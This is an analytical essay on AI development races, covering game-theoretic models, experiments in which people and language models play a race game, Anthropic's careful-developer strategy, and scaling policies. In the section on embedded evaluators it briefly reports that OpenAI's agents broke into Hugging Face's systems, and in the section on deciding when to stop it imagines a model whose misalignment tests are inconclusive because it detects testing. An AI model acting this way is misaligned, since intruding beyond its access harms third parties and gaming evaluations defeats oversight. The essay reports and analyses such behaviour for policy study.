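If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the group as a whole does better by taking the risk. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would do better if all developed safely, but the population ends up developing unsafely. Above 78%, self-interest is enough to make players develop safely.

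At a risk of 60%, unsafe players dominate a short race, but safe players take over in a long one, where steady income matters more than the final prize. If this carries over to AI, caution will be hardest to maintain when developers think they are close to the finish.

Han's group later placed the players in networks where a few had far more connections than the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) report that this made unsafe play less common under almost all conditions. This gives some hope that changing the behaviour of a few influential players could change everyone's. But the simulations had populations of 100 to about 1,000, while only a handful of companies are at the frontier. Those companies all compete with one another, which is more like the fully connected version of the game, where there was no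 such benefit.

### What people do when they are ahead

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play a version of this game in pairs. Each player ran a company, which moved forward one step after a safe choice and one and a half steps after an unsafe one. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 more points that round than a safe one, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

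At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could lose everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, someone who won after six unsafe choices in nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything if the maximum was 60%. The loser of the race did not face this risk.

The results supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour. The researchers added the 10% condition later.

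The results about leading and trailing come from exploratory analyses. The main ones cover 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. For a player who was tied and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8.

Players were also more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind than when they were ahead. If both had just played safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That estimate was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. But if the leader had just made an unsafe choice while the opponent played safe, the combined estimates imply that the odds of another unsafe choice rose slightly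 as the lead grew.

These findings fit the idea that leaders relax and followers take risks, but they are weak evidence for the careful-developer strategy. In this game, a player can get ahead only by making more unsafe choices than the opponent, so there can be no careful leader. This is also why winners had played unsafe more often than losers.

The game's rules also explain the behaviour of players who are behind. A player who expects to lose gains 1.4 points from every unsafe choice and risks nothing, because only winners and those who tie can suffer a setback. A company trailing in the real race would share in any catastrophe it caused, so it should have more reason to hold back. The influence of the opponent's last move is better evidence about real races, since it was strong in every version of the analysis and doesn't depend on who is ahead. It suggests that a leader may become less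 careful if it sees a rival cutting corners.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5-nano's choices depended most on how far ahead or behind it was, Claude Sonnet 5's on the opponent's last move, and those of two Gemini models on the level of risk.

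In races with three to five players, some prompts also described the executive in charge of each company, using six levels of risk tolerance. This is the closest the experiments come to comparing a careful leader with a careless one. The table shows GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe choices.

| Description of the executive | When leading or tied for the lead | When last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 33% |
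| Two most cautious levels | 6% | 12% |
| Two most risk-tolerant levels | 63% | 50% |

When GPT-5-nano was in the lead, it chose unsafe development between 6% and 63% of the time, depending on the executive's character. That difference was much larger than any between first place and last. Cautious executives were safer when ahead, but bold ones took more risks in first place than in last. GPT-5.4-nano, given no character description, chose unsafe development about 85% of the time whatever its position.

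If companies behaved like this, it would matter a lot who was in front. But a prompt that calls an executive cautious is more or less an instruction to play cautiously. Pham and colleagues also count players tied for first as leaders, so when everyone plays safe, everyone counts as a leader, which makes leading look safer than it is.

We also don't know how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a separate, small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may be better at this, but the test didn't include them.

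### A leader that stops and waits

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has the closest formal model of using up a lead. Its two companies want only to maximise their profits, and neither is especially careful.

1. Each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time.
2. A safety threshold rises at a steady speed, *g*, which is less than 1. It represents the capability that alignment research and institutions can handle.
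3. While the more capable company is above the threshold, a disaster may happen at any moment, and would end both companies' profits for good. The danger may grow as the company gets further above the threshold.
4. A company's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink as its rival's capability grows, at a smaller rate β.

In Fudenberg and Koh's "pacing strategy", the company that is behind races until it catches up. This adds no danger, because the danger depends only on how far the more capable company is above the threshold. The leader runs ahead to a distance it chooses, which may be zero, then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. Once both companies are level with each other and with the threshold, they advance at speed *g* with no further risk.

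Whether this arrangement is stable depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger by an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth as much to a company as it is under the actual risk.

| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour | Range if *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
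| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing | Above 1 |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is 0.9 and the leader is slightly ahead of its rival and exactly at the safety threshold. If the leader slows to the pace of safety until the rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader's future profits are worth 0.3396 times its current rate of profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Giving up its lead for a short period of safety leaves it about 1.5% worse off, so it won't slow down if it expects the rival to keep racing.

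The leader does better by slowing down if it can expect its rival to stop racing once the two are level. When both companies start level at the threshold, pacing forever is worth 0.40 to each and racing forever is worth 0.345. Both would gain about 16% if they paced instead of raced, but neither can bring this about alone. As in the extended version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's caution depends on the runner-up. A careful developer that distrusts its rival has good reason to keep its lead.

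The leader also has to stop in time. If safety is too far behind capabilities, waiting for it to catch up means giving up so much growth that the leader prefers to race forever. This is a problem for plans like Magma's, in which a developer scales up aggressively and saves its lead for later. By the time it means to stop, the gap may be too large for stopping to seem worthwhile. A developer that counted the harm to everyone else as well as to its own profits would be willing to wait longer.

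Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the companies do, so the model leaves out the reason to use up a lead, which is to make safety advance faster. But its formulas suggest how much faster safety progress could matter. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the leader is above the threshold. If the careful developer's research raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.6, the upper limit in the table would fall from 1 to 0.8, and racing would no longer be stable, even between companies that cared only about profit. This is perhaps the best formal argument for the strategy, though it assumes that safety research can be sped up by a fifth and that both companies use the results.

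### When the rival's progress is hidden

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a fixed delay between building a system and revealing it. A company that secretly starts racing can build a lead before its rival notices, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. In the middle range of danger, the companies can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough.

Companies can tolerate a longer delay when the danger is greater. With the same values for *g*, α and β, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3, a hazard of 0.6 means that pacing breaks down once the delay exceeds about a quarter of the time a racing company would need to double its profits against a rival that stood still. If the hazard is 0.9, the companies can tolerate a delay of about one and three-quarter doubling times. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.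 Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access like an employee's, could shorten the delay by reporting on the company's unreleased systems.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict this, but the difference comes from timing. Their teams choose a level of safety once and can't respond to one another, so learning that a rival is close can only give a team a reason to cut its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond at any time, so each has less to gain from breaking away if the other will see it. Companies that train one model after another are closer to the second case. But if a single breakthrough could settle the race, companies would have no time to respond, and Armstrong and colleagues' finding would apply.

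### What can one careful company achieve?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies as AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. This transition takes 18 months if the companies race. If a common rule set the pace for all three to maximise their joint profits, it would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. Gan takes the 18-month and 75% assumptions from the AI Futures Project. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

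Each company races because it gains the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. Hurrying also improves its own chance of winning a commercial prize, though it can't improve the chance for the companies as a group. In Gan's main case, a racing company accepts an extra month of delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as would justify it under the common rule.

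One careful company acting alone achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would. If it adopts the rule's slow pace, its rivals cut the share of their computing power that goes to capabilities research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Gan's formulas imply that about 14 of those 18 percentage points come from the careful company no longer adding much danger itself, and only about 4 from its rivals slowing down. Its rivals would finish in about 20 months and the careful company in 69, so it would be far behind, with roughly a 1% chance of the prize.

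More competitors make the race more dangerous. In Gan's main version, the risk is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan gives each new company its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms, and also finds that the industry shifts from safety towards speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though the expected value of building general AI has become negative. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says this is because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, which is also the reason in Tan's model.

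The two papers agree less on how rivals respond to restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a firm can credibly commit to caution. In Gan's model, when one company slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with what every survivor keeps, and speed up if it is small. Gan's main case lies exactly on the boundary between these two outcomes, so a slight slowdown has no effect on rivals.

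Gan also describes an ideal form of open source that would slow companies to the pace of the common rule. If everyone published every capability finding at once, nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would advance the whole field. This would make the race safer by eliminating leads, which is nearly the opposite of relying on a careful leader. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can use them too.

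No company in Gan's model starts ahead, but the formula for the prize shows what a company would lose by giving up a lead. A company four months ahead of two level rivals has about a 40% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level. Using up that lead would reduce its expected value by roughly a tenth. If it cared only about its own profits, it would use up the lead only if doing so raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe from, say, 50% to about 56%. A company that also counted what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe would accept a much smaller improvement.

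## Does a careful developer make its rivals safer or faster?

A careful developer can make its rivals safer by setting an example they copy, and faster by competing with them. Amodei accepts that both effects exist and that they are stronger when a company is in the lead. He thinks Anthropic's record over six years justifies the strategy overall. Most of the evidence comes from that record, because Anthropic has tried more openly than any other developer to improve its competitors.

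### How the race to the top should work

The race to the top can work even if rivals don't share Anthropic's fears, as long as they want the same employees, customers and public approval.

Amodei describes recruitment in the most detail. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down what that practice was. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

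This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and he doesn't name a practice that spread this way. Mowshowitz likes the idea but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever the company is known for. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it, though the rivals might still behave better as long as they believed recruits cared.

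In July 2025 Karnofsky told Wiblin he thought a company could make three contributions much more easily if it had the most powerful or most popular models.

- It can make safety measures cheap and practical, so that competitors are more likely to adopt them.
- It can compete on responsibility. If a good reputation helps it recruit, rivals have a reason to want one too, and may come up with measures of their own.
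- It can inform the world by publishing evidence of how its models behave, whatever its competitors do.

The emphasis on cheap measures comes partly from Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. It funded campaigners who pressed food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Many agreed quickly because the change cost them little and the protests were bad publicity. Karnofsky recalled that companies had kept about half of these pledges, maybe more, and he considered the programme Open Philanthropy's most successful. He thought regulation would have done more good but was far harder to get.

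If AI companies behave like food companies, they will copy whatever requires little sacrifice and keep perhaps half of their promises. They won't copy anything that might lose them the race, so they won't slow down.

### Have rivals copied Anthropic?

The best-documented case is the spread of scaling policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By March 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its policy's effects, it counted their spread among the successes and said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed within a few months.

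Some of the twelve companies might have adopted their policies without Anthropic's example. Karnofsky and others were urging companies to adopt such policies in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. A company that published its policy after the summit was keeping a promise made in front of governments, and may have cared little about what Anthropic had done. OpenAI is better evidence of Anthropic's influence because it published its policy before the summit.

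More companies had promised to publish a safety framework than had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had made the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

A company that others imitate can also lower the standard. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worry that competitors will use this as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They welcome Anthropic's new promise to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguard if the cost is comparable.

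Scaling policies may have had their most lasting effect through the law. Both Anthropic and GovAI's researchers say that these policies informed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. These rules require frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and they apply to companies that would never have followed Anthropic voluntarily. Anthropic also hoped that its policy would create a consensus about when AI becomes dangerous, but it admits that this mostly failed. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they gave other companies and governments little reason to act.

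There is less evidence that rivals have adopted Anthropic's technical methods. To block help with biological weapons, the company built classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic says some other companies have introduced similar classifiers but doesn't name them, and those companies also had their own reasons to block such help.

A safety technique can make rivals both safer and faster. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) acknowledges that methods for making models more helpful and honest often have commercial value. One of its examples is Constitutional AI, which trains a model with less human feedback. The same essay mentions this reduction as an early sign of AI speeding up AI research. A competitor that copied the method could get a better-behaved model and train the next one with less human work.

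Safety practices also spread to Anthropic from other developers. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published results of safety tests each had run on the other's models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were at least as well aligned as its own, though two other OpenAI models showed some worrying behaviour.

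### The pledge on embedded evaluators

The most direct case of imitation came in September 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. He also called on governments to require this of other frontier companies. *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026) reports that Altman promised soon afterwards that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI would probably not have made that promise that week without Anthropic's.

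But OpenAI had been growing more cautious for months. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he told a podcast the company might have to pace AI development. In August, OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed the scaling of its models. It had paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks on models it meant to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* adds that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

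Staff were also putting pressure on both companies. Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026) reports that days before Altman's promise, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly accused both of gambling with people's lives. So Anthropic's example probably explains the form of OpenAI's promise better than it explains why OpenAI was willing to make one.

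OpenAI delivered a weaker programme than Altman had promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, including METR. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but pointed out that the projects were short and narrow, and that none would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety commitments. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages and need its approval for many conversations with staff. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

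By then OpenAI had another reason to act. It said the programme fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies agreed to develop common safety standards. Anthropic's version may also fall short of its promise. In December Mowshowitz wrote that the labs, including Anthropic, were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property.

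Outside evaluators have provided the best example so far of Karnofsky's third contribution, informing the world. According to Boise State Public Radio, a report on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's work prompted concern across the field and added to calls for regulation. Only a frontier company could have supplied that evidence, and it was alarming because Anthropic was moving so fast.

OpenAI has since tried to set an example. It now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman hopes others will build on this, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. In November OpenAI published measurements of how well its successive models predict text, although this shows competitors how much progress it has made. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity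 As Measure of Intelligence* quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking the company for sharing more than Anthropic had. OpenAI did this within months of the Hugging Face attack, so a company can raise the standard for others even if its own record is flawed.

### Does staying behind the frontier avoid speeding it up?

Karnofsky argues in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* that a lab does little to speed up AI development if it never releases anything ahead of its rivals. The argument is plausible, though limited, because releasing a record-breaking model does much more to show competitors what is possible and excite investors than matching existing models does.

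A careful lab that never releases a model more capable than the leader's can still push the leader to move faster. Suppose a company with no serious competitor would release a better model every 12 months. A careful lab then enters the market and takes some of its customers, so the company starts releasing models every 10 months. If each model is as big an improvement as before, the frontier now advances 20% faster.

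Anthropic followed something close to the rule at first. By its own account, it kept the first Claude for safety research in 2022 and offered it to the public only when the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. According to the AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT some three months after Amodei's decision probably pushed others to follow, including Google, which launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023.

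If a public Claude would have had about the same effect as ChatGPT, Anthropic's restraint delayed the boom by about three months. That is a small effect for such a large sacrifice, and it supports Karnofsky's view that one lab makes little difference to the pace. But the boom also showed how much a single release can accelerate everyone else, so it matters whether a careful developer is the first to release something new. Amodei told TIME in 2024 that he suspected he had been right to wait, but it was "not totally clear-cut."

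By then Anthropic had stopped waiting for others. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable AI system on the market. Nine months earlier, Karnofsky had described how a lab could avoid speeding up the field by staying level with its competitors. In July 2025 he told Wiblin that many people thought Anthropic had the best models in the world. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it had overtaken Anthropic (The Next Web, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model*).

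Anthropic has still held back some models, including Mythos for several months in 2026. But it competes for first place, so it no longer meets Karnofsky's condition for adding little speed to the race. A defender of the company has to argue that its rivals would have moved just as fast without it.

### What did Anthropic promise?

When Anthropic released Claude 3, critics accused it of breaking a promise not to advance the frontier, though it does not seem to have made that promise in public. In a 2023 essay, Anthropic said that it generally did not publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress, and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities. It also argued that safety researchers need frontier models, since some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. A careful reader would have expected Anthropic to stay near the frontier, but could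 not have ruled out that it would take the lead.

Some people heard a stronger commitment in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch." *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about a later model, reports that both he and the writer Gwern had this impression, though it was "not a hard public commitment". Gwern recalled talking to Amodei in October 2022 and concluding that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but release only its second-best ones until somebody else moved ahead.

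A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* similarly said an Anthropic employee had told them the company wanted to be near the front of the pack, but not at the front, to avoid accelerating the race. The commenter found this strategy plausible but already feared that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up AI development by racing each other.

An Anthropic employee disputed the idea that the company had made a promise, in the discussion under *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post defending the release of Claude 3. The employee had talked regularly to many senior staff before joining and had never heard them make such a commitment. The staff had said they wanted to think carefully about when to release models, which the employee took as a general approach. The employee attributed the idea of a promise to an honest misunderstanding that grew as people repeated it. A critic replied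 that another employee had described the idea as widespread in 2022, but the first employee thought the critic was misreporting that person.

Two people came away from conversations with Amodei believing much the same thing, which rumour alone can't explain. He may have made a commitment, or they may have mistaken a current intention for one. Either way, Anthropic benefited from seeming more cautious than it turned out to be, and there is little sign that it tried to correct the impression before Claude 3. One commenter argued that a company building such powerful technology has a duty to look for such misunderstandings. Another thought nobody should have believed the promise, because a company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment could never have kept it.

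Releasing Claude 3 could have broken a promise without increasing the danger. Participants in the same discussion cited a poll in which most respondents did not think the release had made AI riskier.

### Money, staff and release dates

*Anthropic AI made the right call* argues that a strong Claude may have slowed progress at the frontier. If OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge high prices and attract enormous investment. When several companies have equally good models, investors split their money and expect smaller profits. If investors would have given a lone leader $30 billion but instead divide it equally among three companies, each gets $10 billion. Total investment would have to triple for each to have as much to spend as the lone leader.

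However, Anthropic probably did not draw on a fixed pool of money. By May 2024 it had raised more than $7 billion from investors including Amazon and Google. Those two compete with Microsoft, which was already backing OpenAI, so they would probably not have put their money into OpenAI instead. Even if the pool were fixed, competition could still do harm. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, dividing the same resources among more firms shifts the industry from safety towards speed.

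Anthropic's effect on the supply of talent depends on what its staff would otherwise be doing. Hiring an engineer who would have joined OpenAI adds little to the total effort on capabilities, but hiring one who would do such work only at a careful company adds a great deal. Anthropic's reputation is especially likely to attract the second kind. Karnofsky partly conceded this when he told Wiblin that some people work on capabilities for the sake of safety, and that AI would advance a little more slowly without them.

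Competitors rarely explain the timing of their model releases, but a memo Altman sent OpenAI's staff in December 2025 is an exception. In it, he declared what the press called a "code red" and postponed work on advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant so that the company could concentrate on ChatGPT. He also said a new reasoning model would come out the following week. According to Mediafax's *ChatGPT în Criză*, Altman was especially worried about Google, whose latest Gemini model had beaten OpenAI's on industry benchmarks. Anthropic's growing popularity with business customers also put pressure on OpenAI. The memo shows that competition changes what OpenAI works on, but Google would probably have caused most of that change even without Anthropic.

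### Is joining the race "being part of the problem"?

Some people think it is wrong to help any company race, regardless of how much that company speeds up the race. Karnofsky compares their view to the usual objection to littering. One piece of litter does hardly any harm, but the world is worse if everyone who reasons that way litters.

He accepted the principle, granting in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* that a world where many people help AI labs seems worse than one where almost nobody does. But he thought the better world was unachievable, because most people building AI don't share his worries and would continue anyway. He therefore wanted critics to judge a lab by its likely effects.

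Karnofsky told Wiblin that his answer holds even under theories of rational choice in which people should ask what would happen if everyone like them did the same. Under those theories, he should stay out of the race if his choice were correlated with his rivals' choices. He thinks they are barely correlated, because his rivals don't reason as he does. He said that the idea of AI companies all wishing they could slow down together explained "almost nothing" about the problem.

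That was easier to believe in July 2025 than it is now. Exame reported that in September 2026 Altman told his staff OpenAI could adjust its pace, possibly together with other labs, though he acknowledged that some might not agree. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing". If these leaders mean what they say, several big companies are in the situation Karnofsky dismissed, and a careful developer that keeps racing shares the blame for it. But they may not mean it, since they can praise restraint without slowing down.

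Karnofsky's answer is also in some tension with the race to the top. He argues that competitors won't respond if worried people leave the race, but he expects them to respond when a careful company sets a good example. Both can be true if competitors will adopt easy practices to attract staff but won't slow down. The spread of scaling policies fits this explanation well. OpenAI's delay of its largest training run in August 2026 fits it less well, because the delay must have been expensive. But OpenAI was reacting to its own accident, so the delay is weak evidence of how it responds to a competitor's example.

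### How high is the top?

In December 2026, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and that it encourages others to join both races. He thinks Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate. If so, competitors that match it will still be dangerous, and they will have built more powerful systems sooner. Amodei can reject this conclusion because he believes careful companies can make the risks very small.

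Some of what Anthropic has written supports Mowshowitz. When it revised its scaling policy in February, it said the safeguards it had planned for much more capable models might be impossible without collective action. In September Amodei wrote that companies also had to slow down, and he sought help with this from other companies and governments. By Anthropic's own account, a company acting alone can no longer set a high enough standard for others to copy.

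Mowshowitz also points out that a company can lead the race to the top from second place. Amodei agrees in a footnote, though he thinks the effect is weaker. The timing of Anthropic's two clearest successes supports Mowshowitz, since neither required an undisputed lead. Anthropic published the first scaling policy in 2023, six months before Claude 3, and as late as May 2024 TIME described it as the smallest, youngest and least well financed of the frontier developers. It made its pledge on embedded evaluators in the same month that OpenAI claimed to have overtaken it.

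A company that fell far behind would probably lose this influence, because ambitious researchers would stop choosing it over its competitors. But the two cases suggest that a careful developer could get much of the benefit by staying close behind the leader, as some of Anthropic's early supporters thought it had promised to do. It would then speed up the race less.

### Why the two effects are hard to add up

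There is better evidence that Anthropic has influenced its rivals' safety practices than that it has made them faster, partly because imitation is easier to see. Companies publish dated safety policies, so outsiders can tell who came first, but they don't announce that they cut safety tests short because they were losing customers to Claude. The effect on speed could therefore be larger and still leave less evidence. Most of what rivals have copied is documents and promises, and nobody has measured how much these reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

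Even if we knew the size of both effects, we would still need a way to compare them, because one is a change in safety and the other is a change in time. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 30% without the careful developer, and its good example reduces that risk by some fraction. Suppose also that the risk rises with each month sooner that powerful AI arrives because of the developer, since the world has less time to prepare. The table shows how many months of acceleration would cancel the benefit. All the numbers are invented.

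| Reduction in risk from rivals' imitation | Each month adds 0.25 points | Each month adds 0.5 points | Each month adds 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (from 30% to 28.5%) | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 10% (from 30% to 27%) | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 20% (from 30% to 24%) | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |

People who disagree about Anthropic often disagree about these inputs. Someone who thinks the extra time would be wasted should consider losing a month almost harmless, and would then approve of almost any company that improves its competitors. Amodei took roughly that view of 2023, when he thinks AI models were too weak for researchers to have learned much from a slowdown. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, each month by which Anthropic speeds up the field does far more harm today than it did when the company was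 founded, and its example has to do proportionally more good to make up for it.

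## How would a careful developer know when to stop?

A careful developer can decide when to stop by using its judgement at the time, by following thresholds it wrote in advance, or by letting someone outside the company decide. Wasil asked Karnofsky about the first two. Anthropic began with written thresholds in 2023 but has since moved a long way towards judgement, mainly because it fears what its rivals would do while it waited.

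"Stopping" can mean holding back a finished model, delaying the training of the next one, or giving up capabilities work altogether. Every stop described below is a delay or a withheld model, and no leading developer has given up capabilities work.

### Three ways to decide

Deciding before each new model whether to stop lets a company use everything it knows at the time, but it makes each added risk look small. Suppose a company builds a new model whenever it estimates the added risk of catastrophe at 2% or less. After twelve such models, the total risk could be as high as about 22%, although nobody at the company ever approved a risk that large.

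A shrinking lead makes judgement even harder. In the discussion of *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate history*, one writer imagines a future Anthropic that finds signs of misalignment and retrains its model. The results are inconclusive because the model can tell when it is being tested. Three weeks in, 40% of the company is working on the problem. By the time the lead is down to a month, everyone is eager to release one of the versions with inconclusive results. The writer doubts that a company as optimistic as Anthropic would conclude that another month of safety research wouldn't be enough.

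A company can avoid some of this pressure by writing its thresholds before it knows what it would give up by stopping. But the people writing them have to guess which abilities will turn out to be dangerous and how to measure them. An exact test may soon be obsolete, while a vague one leaves the decision to judgement again. The company can also rewrite its thresholds, and it has the strongest reason to do so just before they would make it stop and let a rival overtake it.

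An outsider has no stake in the company's lead, but needs to know nearly as much about its models as the company does and have the power to stop it. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes that competitors stop together. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work. The other developers, once notified, pause related work until adequate precautions are in place. In the purely voluntary version, only public pressure enforces the pause, so a developer that ignored the alert would gain on the others. A government could require every company within its borders to pause, but it might hesitate if it feared that companies elsewhere would pull ahead.

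In June 2026 OpenAI argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A day later Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. Both positions are reasonable, and both allow the company to keep developing AI until someone else acts.

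### How a scaling policy works

A scaling policy is an attempt to write the stopping rule in advance. The company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving people with basic scientific training significant help in making a biological weapon, and tests its models for that ability. It also describes the safeguards a model with that ability would need and promises not to go further until they are in place.

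Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Claude Opus 4 became the first Anthropic model to need ASL-3 in May 2025, after tests suggested it might help novices build biological weapons. ASL-3 safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had them ready, so it released the model without having to stop.

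Defenders of scaling policies hope that the prospect of a delay will make a company build its safeguards in time, so that the delay never comes. Anthropic considers this "forcing function" one of its policy's past successes. The case is harder when nobody knows how to build adequate safeguards for a model, because the company would then have to wait for as long as the research took.

### From a promise to a plan

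Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy's first version, published in September 2023, as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did, except in extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly.

Anthropic began to loosen the details in October 2024. It replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, and it allowed six months between full rounds of testing instead of three. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the three-month schedule left too little time to improve its methods. It also admitted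 some small lapses. One set of tests was three days late, and some tests had left out standard techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It concluded from these lapses that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its compliance.

Under the 2024 version, Anthropic might also lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. The company could therefore relax its requirements in a close race more than a year before the change that drew most of the criticism.

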